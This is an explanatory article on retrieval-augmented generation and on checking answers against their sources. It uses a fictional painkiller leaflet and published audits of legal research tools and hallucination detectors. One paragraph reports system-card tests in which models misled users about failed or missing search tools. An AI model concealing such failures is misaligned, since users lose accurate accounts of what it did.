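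Each document also needs a date and a status, such as "current" or "withdrawn", because nothing in the text of an old leaflet shows that a newer one exists. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a California ruling on vehicle searches as if it were still valid, and cited the decision that had overturned it as support. The pharmacy can replace an outdated leaflet, but a law firm can't delete old cases because lawyers still need them, so its software has to filter the results by status or label them.

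The software then splits each document into shorter pieces, called chunks. A chunk of one or two sentences can match a question closely but may lose the context that gives it meaning. A chunk of several pages keeps the context, but it covers many subjects, matches none of them well and takes up more of the prompt. Suppose the Veltadol leaflet has the heading "Adults with kidney disease", followed by "Take no more than three tablets in 24 hours." If the software splits the text between the two, the second chunk contains the limit but not the group it applies to. Splitting just before each heading, and copying the drug's name and the relevant heading into every chunk, prevents this.

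### Indexing by words or by meaning

A keyword index records which words each chunk contains. Chunks that share more words with the question, especially rare words, rank higher. This works well for exact names such as "Veltadol" and for product codes. But if a customer asks "how many can I have a day?", a keyword search may miss a chunk that reads "do not exceed six tablets in 24 hours".

The alternative is an embedding index. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes one for each chunk in advance and one for each question as it arrives. Embeddings can match a question to a chunk that uses different words, but they can also match texts that are only superficially similar. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, and it returned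 a real case by another judge. They suspect that the embedding search matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, William Luther.

Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results. A common method scores each chunk 1/(60 + its rank) in each list and adds the scores, which favours chunks that rank fairly high in both.

An embedding search usually ranks chunks by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For a question *q* and a passage *p*:

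cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*p*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squares. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three made-up ones are enough to show the method. Suppose the question "What is the maximum daily dose of Veltadol for adults?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0.0), and the pharmacy has forgotten to delete the old leaflet:

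| Passage | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Old leaflet: "The maximum daily dose for adults is eight tablets." | (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.99 |
| Current leaflet: "Adults should not take more than six tablets in 24 hours." | (0.6, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.93 |
| Storage advice: "Keep the tablets in their box, away from children." | (0.1, 0.4, 0.9) | 0.32 |

For the current leaflet, the top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.90. The question's list has length 1 and the passage's has length 0.97, so the similarity is 0.90 / (1 × 0.97) = 0.93.

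The search correctly ranks the storage advice last, but it ranks the old leaflet first because its wording is closest to the question. Cosine similarity doesn't measure whether a passage is current or true. If the software retrieved only the top passage, the model would get the wrong limit and nothing to contradict it.

### How many passages to retrieve

The software passes on the *k* highest-ranked chunks, and the pharmacy has to choose *k*. The usual measure of success is recall at *k*:

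recall at *k* = relevant chunks among the first *k* / all relevant chunks in the collection

Suppose the pharmacy writes 200 test questions, each answered by a single chunk. If the search returns the right chunk among its first five results for 184 of the questions, recall at 5 is 92%.

Only another search can fix the other 16 cases, because the right chunk is missing from the prompt. The model can't quote a leaflet it hasn't been given, and a fact check against the retrieved chunks has nothing to compare the claim with. Even a correct dose from the model's training would be ungrounded. If the model answers 95% of questions correctly when it has the right chunk, the share it answers correctly from the leaflets is 0.92 × 0.95, or about 87%. A better model can raise that to 92% at most.

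Some questions need several chunks. A customer with kidney disease who asks about taking Veltadol with another drug needs both the kidney limit and the section on interactions. If the search finds only one of them, recall is 50% but the answer is incomplete, so for questions like this the pharmacy should count how often the search finds every chunk needed.

A larger *k* raises recall, but it also lengthens the prompt and adds more passages that only look relevant. At some point the extra text stops helping. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) truncated the source text for three sets of test questions to 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens. The share of questions whose text had enough information to answer them changed modestly between 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and hardly at all after that.

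The first search can retrieve more chunks if a reranker then selects the best ones. The first search compares embeddings that the software computed separately for the question and each chunk. A reranker is a model that processes the question and a chunk together, so it can detect that a chunk concerns children when the question concerns adults. It is too slow to run on the whole collection, so the software might retrieve 50 candidates, rerank them and keep the best five. If the software retrieves too few candidates, the right chunk may not be among them. The reranker can also push it out of the top five, so the pharmacy should measure recall again after reranking.

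### Writing the prompt and asking for citations

The prompt now contains the pharmacy's standing instructions, the customer's question and the chunks, each with a number, a title and a date. The pharmacy has to decide whether the model may add knowledge from its training. This would let it answer more questions, but customers couldn't tell which parts of an answer come from a leaflet. For doses, the pharmacy should restrict the model to the chunks. Every dose should then be traceable, although the assistant will decline some questions it could have answered correctly. The instructions also have to cover questions the chunks don't answer, for example by having the model refer the customer to a pharmacist.

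The model should cite a chunk's number after each claim, as it writes. Some systems add citations afterwards, which lets the model write a claim first and look for support later. In numerous answers, Westlaw's tool made a claim based on an overruled or reversed case without citing the case, so the claims most likely to be false were the hardest to verify. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations afterwards and left out those to overruled cases.

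Simple code can confirm that a cited chunk exists and that any quoted words appear in it. Determining whether the chunk supports the claim is harder and requires a fact check.

### When the passages don't contain the answer

Suppose a customer with kidney disease asks for her daily limit, and the search finds the chunk for adults in general but misses the one about kidney disease. The chunk it finds names the right drug and gives a daily limit, so any measure of relevance will rate it highly. But an answer of six tablets, taken from that chunk, would be twice her limit in the leaflet.

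Joren and colleagues call a context *sufficient* if it contains enough information to give a definitive answer. In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a check for sufficiency would accept the pharmacy's old leaflet for the question about adults.

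Before generating an answer, the software can check for insufficient context by giving a language model the question and the chunks and asking whether the chunks are enough to answer it. Joren and colleagues tested this on 115 difficult cases that people had labelled. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, judged 93% of them correctly. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted about 4 of the 53 insufficient contexts and wrongly rejected about 4 of the 62 sufficient ones. That is accurate enough to be useful, though the sample is small and newer models may do better.

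Without such a check, models often answer anyway. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Google's small open model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and to 66.1% with insufficient context. Questions with insufficient passages may also be harder, which could explain part of the rise. Larger models declined less often once they had retrieved text:

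| Model | Declined without retrieval | Declined with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of this drop is intended, since a model with a good source should answer. But all the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text on the subject makes a model more confident. They tested models from 2024, and the rates for current models could be quite different.

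The simplest remedy is for the model to decline whenever the check finds the context insufficient. This would also block many correct answers, because the leading models in the study correctly answered 35–62% of the questions that had insufficient context. Often the model had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the passage filled a gap in what it knew. Some questions needed only a yes or no, so a guess had an even chance of being right. But the study's questions were mostly about public facts. A model is less likely to have learned the details of a particular drug's leaflet, so the pharmacy would lose fewer correct answers by declining.

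Joren and colleagues tried a softer rule, under which the model declined to answer when a score combining the result of the check with the model's own estimate of its confidence fell below a threshold. With a higher threshold, the model answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right. Compared with using confidence alone, the combined score raised accuracy on the answered questions by more than 10% for Gemma on one dataset, at the strictest settings. It made no difference on another dataset. Joren and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know", but these models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

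The system can also search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which the check also identifies what information is missing. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system searches again for "rashes" and "adverse events". On 824 questions that need several facts, the system answered 90.1% correctly while choosing among four document collections. The accuracy gain over ordinary retrieval was up to 34%. Google was testing its own product, and the system also plans searches and rewrites questions, so the gain can't be attributed to the check alone. For the pharmacy, the same approach would trigger a second search for "Veltadol kidney disease".

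Sometimes the search tool fails and the model gets no context. *System cards* are the reports that AI companies publish about a model's safety tests. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI disabled tools such as web browsing, or made them return errors, and counted how often a model misled the user instead of admitting the problem. The rate was 61% for its older model o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention a missing search tool ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. The pharmacy doesn't have to rely on the model to report a failed search, because its own software can detect the failure and send a fixed message.

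### The same model with and without search

To measure what retrieval adds, researchers can test one model twice, with search on and off. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 and o3, using requests for long answers about people, objects and general concepts. A grading model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer and looked them up on the web. The table combines OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* with OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. It shows the percentage of claims that were false:

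| Subject of the request | gpt-5-thinking, no search | gpt-5-thinking, search | o3, no search | o3, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Objects, including people and places | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Search reduced both models' false claims on every set, most of all on biographies, where they fell by about three quarters. Biographies are full of dates and places that a model may not remember. The choice of model mattered even more, since gpt-5-thinking without search made fewer false claims than o3 with search on all three sets. A company whose assistant makes too many errors should therefore try a newer model as well as a better index.

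The gain is larger on short factual questions. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking without web access gave 55% correct and 40% wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions with short answers. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite 95.1% correct for the same model with search, so at most 4.9% were wrong. They think the test can measure little further improvement, since about 3% of its reference answers are probably wrong.

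Models make more factual errors in ordinary use than the long-answer tests suggest. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, on prompts typical of real conversations and with search on, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. There is no matching figure with search off. These rates are approximate, because people and the grading model agreed on only 75% of the claims they both checked. The hallucination section of GPT-6 Astra's system card covers conversations in which users had reported errors, and doesn't separate results with search from those without.

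HalluHard is a more demanding test of whether sources support an answer. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model has to cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming. A judging model then finds the source, reads the full text if necessary, and marks the claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge looks for invented software packages and functions, and scores each answer as a whole instead of each claim. Fan and colleagues checked the judge against two people on more than 120 claims, and it agreed with them 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

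| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search cut the average rate by half for Opus and by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Opus did slightly worse on programming. Outside programming, these rates mostly measure ungrounded claims, which aren't necessarily false. A model without search has to cite references from memory, and a true claim with a faulty citation counts against it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

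When asked follow-up questions, the models repeated between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from their first answers. The pharmacy's software should therefore search again for every question and not treat the assistant's earlier answers as sources. If a customer follows up with "and for my husband?", the software first has to rewrite that as a complete question, because a search for those words alone would find nothing about Veltadol.

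### An audit of legal research tools

Laboratories test their own models, usually with a general web search. But Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested products that lawyers were already paying for. Some of the sellers had advertised that retrieval avoided or eliminated hallucinations. The team wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so nobody could accuse them of choosing questions the tools had failed. These included bar exam questions, questions about recent changes in the law or disagreements between courts, and questions that rested on a false assumption.

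The team ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They graded refusals and answers without citations as incomplete. A second grader, who hadn't seen the first grades, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
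|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often each tool's complete answers were wrong or badly sourced. For Ask Practical Law AI, this was almost half the time. Its overall hallucination rate matched Lexis+ AI's only because it so often gave no complete answer. A comparison of retrieval products therefore needs both the overall rate and the rate among complete answers.

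All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval, so retrieval probably helped, though the tools differ from GPT-4 in other ways too. Westlaw's high hallucination rate may be partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and so had more room for errors.

These figures don't measure the error rate of today's legal tools, because the products and the models behind them are more than two years old, and LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test. The questions were also deliberately difficult. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way for Lexis+ AI and slightly more for Westlaw. But the audit disproves the advertising of the time, and a buyer can repeat its method on a current product.

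### Wrong document or wrong reading

Two tools with the same error rate may need different repairs. The legal tools list the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare these with each hallucinated answer and look for likely causes. Some answers had more than one:

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
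| The tool used a source that didn't apply, such as an overruled case | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned from the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's errors came most often from retrieval. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, which is a different concept. Westlaw often found useful documents but misinterpreted them. It reported that a court had recognised players' rights to content they created in the game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, which ran the game. A better index would help only with the first error. The percentages for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI are each based on only about 35 answers, so small differences mean little.

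Fan and colleagues found a similar split on their questions about research papers. Search reduced the share of claims with a wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share with content that the source didn't support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5% and from 73.8% to 51.6%. With search, most of the remaining errors were in claims that correctly cited a real paper. Not all of these were reading errors, because many of the papers were PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results. A model might therefore cite the right paper after seeing only a summary, without the relevant text in its prompt.

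Joren and colleagues found that even when the prompt contained enough information, models gave some wrong answers, usually more often than they declined to answer. In some cases, the model failed to combine facts from several passages or to do the arithmetic. In others, the passage disagreed with the answer key, so the model may have read it correctly. The team couldn't determine the cause of a substantial number of the wrong answers.

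The pharmacy can separate the two kinds of error more clearly, because it knows which chunk answers each of its 200 test questions. Suppose the assistant gets 20 of them wrong. The team puts the correct chunk into the prompt by hand and runs those 20 again. If 13 are now right, retrieval probably caused those errors, and the team should look at the splitting, the index and the value of *k*. The other seven are still wrong, so the team has to change the instructions or the model, or rely on a fact check to catch them.

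## Checking the answer against its sources

A model with the right leaflet in its prompt can still write something that the leaflet doesn't support. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 test by Vectara, which sells a checker for such errors. When the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI summarised a supplied document, their hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, although it rarely guesses when answering from memory. The pharmacy therefore can't assume that a model that rarely guesses will also report a leaflet accurately.

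### Splitting the answer and scoring each claim

Suppose a customer asks how to take Veltadol, and the assistant answers: "Adults can take one or two tablets at a time, up to six in 24 hours. Leave at least two hours between doses. If you have kidney disease, the limit is three tablets. You can drink alcohol while taking Veltadol." The current leaflet requires four hours between doses and doesn't mention alcohol.

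The checker first splits the answer into claims that each make one statement and can stand alone. The answer's first sentence contains two. "The limit is three tablets" has to become "Adults with kidney disease should take no more than three Veltadol tablets in 24 hours", because without the condition the checker would compare three with the general limit of six and flag a correct claim. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model for this step. The model splits one sentence at a time and has to keep every negation, quantity and time. It doesn't receive the source, which could influence how it words the claims. When the team split whole answers at once, recall on question answering fell from 89% to 83% and precision rose slightly. The checker also lost track of which sentence each claim came from.

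Next, the checker pairs each claim with passages from the source and scores how well each passage supports it. The scores below are made up:

| Claim | Closest passage in the leaflet | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults can take one or two tablets at a time | "Take one or two tablets." | 0.97 | Supported |
| Adults can take up to six tablets in 24 hours | "Adults should not take more than six tablets in 24 hours." | 0.98 | Supported |
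| Adults should leave at least two hours between doses | "Wait at least four hours before the next dose." | 0.03 | Contradicted |
| Adults with kidney disease can take up to three tablets in 24 hours | "Adults with kidney disease: take no more than three tablets in 24 hours." | 0.94 | Supported |
| People can drink alcohol while taking Veltadol | "Do not take Veltadol with other painkillers." | 0.08 | Not in the leaflet |

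A simple way to combine the scores is to take the best passage for each claim and then the worst claim in the answer. For claims *c* and passages *p*:

answer score = min over *c* of ( max over *p* of support(*c*, *p*) )

The result here is 0.03, so the answer fails at a threshold of 0.7. Using an average would make the check easier to pass. These five scores average 0.60, and ten more correct claims at 0.97 would raise the average to 0.85 even with both errors still in the answer.

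The two failed claims need different treatment. A later step could correct the interval from the leaflet, but the leaflet contains nothing to replace the claim about alcohol.

Taking only the single best passage can fail when the evidence lies in two places. If the software had split the kidney limit from its heading, for example, neither chunk would support the claim. Yu and colleagues' system therefore checks each claim twice. It first compares the claim with overlapping chunks of 25 sentences, and a contradiction in any chunk outranks support in another. It then checks the claim against the whole source. The second check raised recall from 66% to 72% on one set of answers but made no difference to F1 on a larger set.

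Splitting the answer helped more with finding the exact unsupported words than with detecting whether the answer contained an error. When the team skipped this step and asked the same model to mark unsupported text in a single pass, F1 for the marked text dropped from 40% to 8%. F1 for detecting whether there was any error dropped only from 78% to 73%, so a pharmacy that only wants to block bad answers may not need the full procedure.

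### What each kind of checker needs

The scoring step can use several kinds of checker, and some methods skip the source altogether. They differ in which meaning of "hallucination" they test:

| Method | What it needs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | The source, in short passages | Whether the claim is grounded |
| Small trained checker | The source, and training examples of supported and unsupported claims | Whether the claim is grounded |
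| Detector that marks words | The source, and training answers with the unsupported words marked | Whether each word or phrase is grounded |
| Language model as judge | The source and written instructions | Whether the claim is grounded |
| Repeated sampling | Several more answers from the same model | Whether the model is consistent |
| Signals inside the model | The model's probabilities, activations or attention | Whether the model is uncertain |
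| Fresh web search | A search tool and one of the checkers above | Whether the claim is factual, if the pages found are right |
| Formal rules | A narrow policy written as logic | Whether the answer obeys the policy |

It isn't always clear what a published score measures. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) counts any incorrect answer as a hallucination, while LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* checks only whether the supplied text logically supports a statement.

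An entailment model is a classifier that decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Like embedding similarity, its score can miss a small difference that changes the meaning. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a checker that used both kinds of score and was set to catch about 95% of hallucinated answers. At that setting, the checker flagged no correct answers in a test with artificial errors, but it flagged every correct answer in a test with answers that ChatGPT had written for the HaluEval test set.

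Small checkers learn from documents paired with supported and unsupported claims. MiniCheck, an early one, learned from synthetic examples. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question, such as whether a document supports a claim, with a probability instead of text. According to Hobbs and Hinson, decision models hold the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. A company can also use one as the first stage of a cascade, which passes uncertain claims to a larger model. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), Do Rosario and Atef tested this on 495 claims. The small and large models were about equally accurate but made different errors, and the cascade changed the cost more than the accuracy.

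Detectors that mark unsupported words show an editor which phrase to fix, but they depend heavily on their training data. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) contains 6,461 answers in which people marked the unsupported words, covering six tasks from translation to biography. One detector, trained on RAGTruth, had an F1 of 0.87 on questions from that collection and 0.32 on a different set of summaries. GPT-5-mini, prompted to do the same job, scored 0.60 and 0.39. Another detector was trained on examples of which 96% contained hallucinations, and it flagged far too much wherever errors were rare. A pharmacy that trains its own detector should therefore include correct answers in roughly the proportion it expects from customers. It should also test the detector on every source format it uses, since AlignScore, a sentence-level checker, wrongly flagged many sentences when the source was a structured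 record instead of prose.

A language model used as a judge needs no training data, so it is the easiest method to start with. GPT-5-mini had the best sentence-level score in Huang and Lane's comparison, and its results varied least between tasks. Reasoning before judging raised its word-level F1 from 0.43 to 0.50, and that of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, from 0.30 to 0.44. Reasoning has helped models that judge grounding more clearly than it has helped guard models.

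Repeated sampling tests something else. The software asks the model the same question several times and measures how well the answers agree. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, write the usual score as the average similarity over all pairs of *K* answers:

consistency = 2 / (*K*(*K* − 1)) × Σ similarity(*yᵢ*, *yⱼ*)

If similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, three answers that give limits of six, six and eight tablets score 0.33, because one of the three pairs matches. The method needs no source, but a model with the old leaflet in its prompt may give eight every time and get a perfect score.

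Results for SelfCheckGPT, the best-known method of this kind, depend heavily on how researchers set it up. Yu and colleagues used ten extra answers and a fixed threshold, and found that it caught only 14% to 17% of hallucinated answers. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) used three extra answers and a different scoring method. Their version caught over 90% on RAGTruth, but about four in five of its flags were wrong.

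Signals inside the model are cheaper because they can come from the original answer. The simplest is the average uncertainty over its *T* tokens:

uncertainty = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token)

A high value means the model gave its own words low probabilities. Other methods use activations or attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it writes. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) presents one that needs neither labelled examples nor extra answers, and recommends it as a complement to external checks. Like a probe, this method won't work on the pharmacy's rented model. Chen and colleagues tried a different attention-based detector, ReDeEP, which couldn't process 14% to 22% of the answers in their test because the source texts were too long.

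### How accurate the checkers are

For years researchers tested checkers mainly on RAGTruth. Its question-answering part has 5,767 answers from six models that are now old, with hallucination rates from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The labels are also incomplete. When other researchers relabelled 408 of the answers, the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865. Under the original labels, a checker would have lost points for correctly flagging one of the unmarked errors.

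Several newer tests have replaced RAGTruth. One of them, RAGTruth++, uses the relabelled answers. Yu and colleagues reviewed the labels for 2,675 answers and published them as RAGTruth-Enhance, but people rechecked only the 58% of cases where a language model disagreed with the original label. Errors that both the model and the original annotators missed could remain, which may favour checkers that use language models. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, built TRIVIA+, which has sources of up to 94,000 characters and up to six annotators per answer. LLM-AggreFact combines eleven datasets. More than half of the 29,320 claims in its test set come from RAGTruth, but it gives each dataset equal weight.

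LLM-AggreFact ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Random guessing would score 50%. In November 2026 the best published score was 79.5%. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, also scored 79.5%. It breaks a claim into parts, gives each part to two decision models and often to a larger general model, and combines their answers by a fixed rule.

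Equal scores can hide different errors. The table gives the two rates separately, with the false positive rate for TRIVIA+ calculated from its other published results:

| Test | Share of bad cases | Checker | Bad cases caught | Good cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, claims | 22% | One decision model | 67% | 11% |
| LLM-AggreFact, claims | 22% | GauntletScore | 77% | 18% |
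| LLM-AggreFact, sample of 2,992 claims | about half | Large general model as judge | 80% | 20% |
| TRIVIA+, whole answers | 35% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 82% | about 29% |
| RAGTruth, whole answers, original labels | 35% | Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | 78% | 10% |

The last row comes from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) and shows the best of five training runs. The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows are not a ranking, but none of these checkers is close to reliable. When Yu and colleagues replaced their judge, GPT-4o mini, with the newer and stronger GLM-4.7, their system caught 99% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth-Enhance, but a third of its flags were wrong, up from 22%.

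The pharmacy should worry most about answers that are right except for one detail. The most similar part of LLM-AggreFact has 558 summaries of news articles, 57 of which contain unsupported content. The decision model caught 21 of these and GauntletScore caught 33, so even the better system missed about two in five. These rates are rough because there are so few cases. Hobbs and Hinson looked at 15 summaries that only GauntletScore had judged correctly, and in eight of them the correct judgment depended on checking the summary one sentence at a time.

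Some of the apparent errors are mistakes in the test's human labels. In training for TRIVIA+, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 review the passages that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely, and it classified 64% of them as human labelling errors. That figure is only a rough guide because it relies on one model's assessment of another.

#### From benchmark to live service

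A checker tested on artificial errors can look much better than it is. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on HaluEval, whose wrong answers ChatGPT had written on request, and it reached an F1 of 99.6%. The same method scored 67% on RAGTruth and 66% on TRIVIA+, where the errors occurred naturally. Both checkers also did worse on longer sources in TRIVIA+. The judge's F1 fell from 71% for sources under 1,000 characters to 62% for those over 5,000, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 73% to 50%.

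The share of bad answers also differs in a live service. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports a field test of a Korean financial assistant that uses retrieval. People found errors in 960 of the 2,265 answers they checked. Experts examined 434 of those errors and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, which suggests that about 21.9% of all the answers were hallucinated, if the unexamined errors were similar.

Suppose that service used the judge from TRIVIA+, and the judge performed as it did in the test. Of every 1,000 answers, about 219 would be hallucinated, and the judge would catch 180 of them. It would also flag about 226 of the other 781. Only 44% of its flags would be correct, compared with 60% on TRIVIA+, because hallucinations are less common in the service's answers. The pharmacy has to repeat this calculation with a labelled sample of its own answers, since a service with better documents and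 a newer model could have far fewer errors.

### How false flags add up

A small error rate per claim can become a large one per answer. If a checker wrongly flags a share *f* of supported claims, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a completely correct answer with *n* claims is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For *f* = 3% and eight claims, this is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%. Eight claims is a realistic number: the 916 answers that the RAGTruth detector flagged contained 8.7 claims on average. The assumed 3% is more optimistic than the rates Hobbs and Hinson measured:

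| Supported claims wrongly flagged | Where the rate comes from | Correct eight-claim answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | Needed to keep the last column near 5% | 5% |
| 3% | Assumed | 22% |
| 7% | One decision model on RAGTruth | 45% |
| 11% | The same model, average of all eleven datasets | 60% |
| 18% | GauntletScore, average of all eleven datasets | 80% |

In practice, errors are probably not independent, since a checker that has trouble with one awkward passage may reject every claim that depends on that passage. At an error rate of 3% per claim, the share of correct answers flagged could be as low as 3%, if the errors always fall in the same answers, and no higher than 24%. Assuming independence therefore gives a result close to the worst case.

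The pharmacy can reduce the number of false flags by checking fewer claims. If three of the eight claims concern doses, intervals or interactions, and it checks only those, the 22% falls to about 9%. Adding a simple rule that compares numbers in dose claims could add false flags, since one such rule in GauntletScore rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones.

Agreement between checkers is more useful for accepting claims. When both of GauntletScore's decision models confidently found support, the verdict was right for 98.7% of 5,911 claims. This settled only a fifth of all claims, and the rest went to the larger model.

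### Grounding checks sold as a service

The pharmacy can also buy a check, such as the one Amazon announced for its Bedrock Guardrails in July 2024, according to BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* (2024). According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the customer's software supplies the source, the question and the answer, much as in Han and colleagues' hallucination detector. The service returns a grounding score for whether the source supports the answer and a relevance score for whether the answer addresses the question. In AWS's example, the source names the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for Japan's. "The capital of Japan is London" fails on grounding, and "The capital of UK is London" fails on relevance.

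The customer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score and, as with Bedrock's content filters, can choose reporting instead of blocking. The source can have up to 100,000 characters, the question 1,000 and the answer 5,000. If the software supplies several sources, the service evaluates them together.

The grounding check has two tiers. The Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The Standard tier, new for grounding checks in October 2026, accepts answers that include reasoning or conversation, and scores answers with the same meaning but different wording more consistently. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends the Standard tier to customers whose strict checks block too many valid answers. AWS's documentation gives no figures for how many false flags this tier removes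 or how many real errors it lets through.

The pharmacy may want to keep some of the old strictness. "You can take three tablets in the morning and three at night" breaks the rule of one or two at a time, even though it looks like a reasonable inference from a limit of six a day. The pharmacy should collect answers like this and run them through both tiers. If it switches, it has to retest its thresholds anyway, because the same answer can get different scores on the two tiers. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational and reasoned answers on the Standard tier.

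The choice of tier may depend on language, because Classic supports only English, French and Spanish. Customers who write in Polish, for example, need Standard. Standard is available for grounding checks in 11 AWS regions and may process requests in a different region from the one the company uses. A company with health data should clear this with its lawyers first. Classic is also the default, so an engineer who later updates the settings without naming a tier will switch the check back to Classic.

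Vectara's checker is also available through an API. At the company's recommended threshold, Yu and colleagues found that it caught 27% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth++ and 61% in RAGTruth-Enhance. It raised few false alarms, as 100% and 89% of its flags, respectively, were correct. Vectara's original leaderboard uses the company's own detection model, according to Tamber, Bao and colleagues in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. If the detector misses as many errors there, the true hallucination rates of the newest models may be higher than 6.5% to 19.2%.

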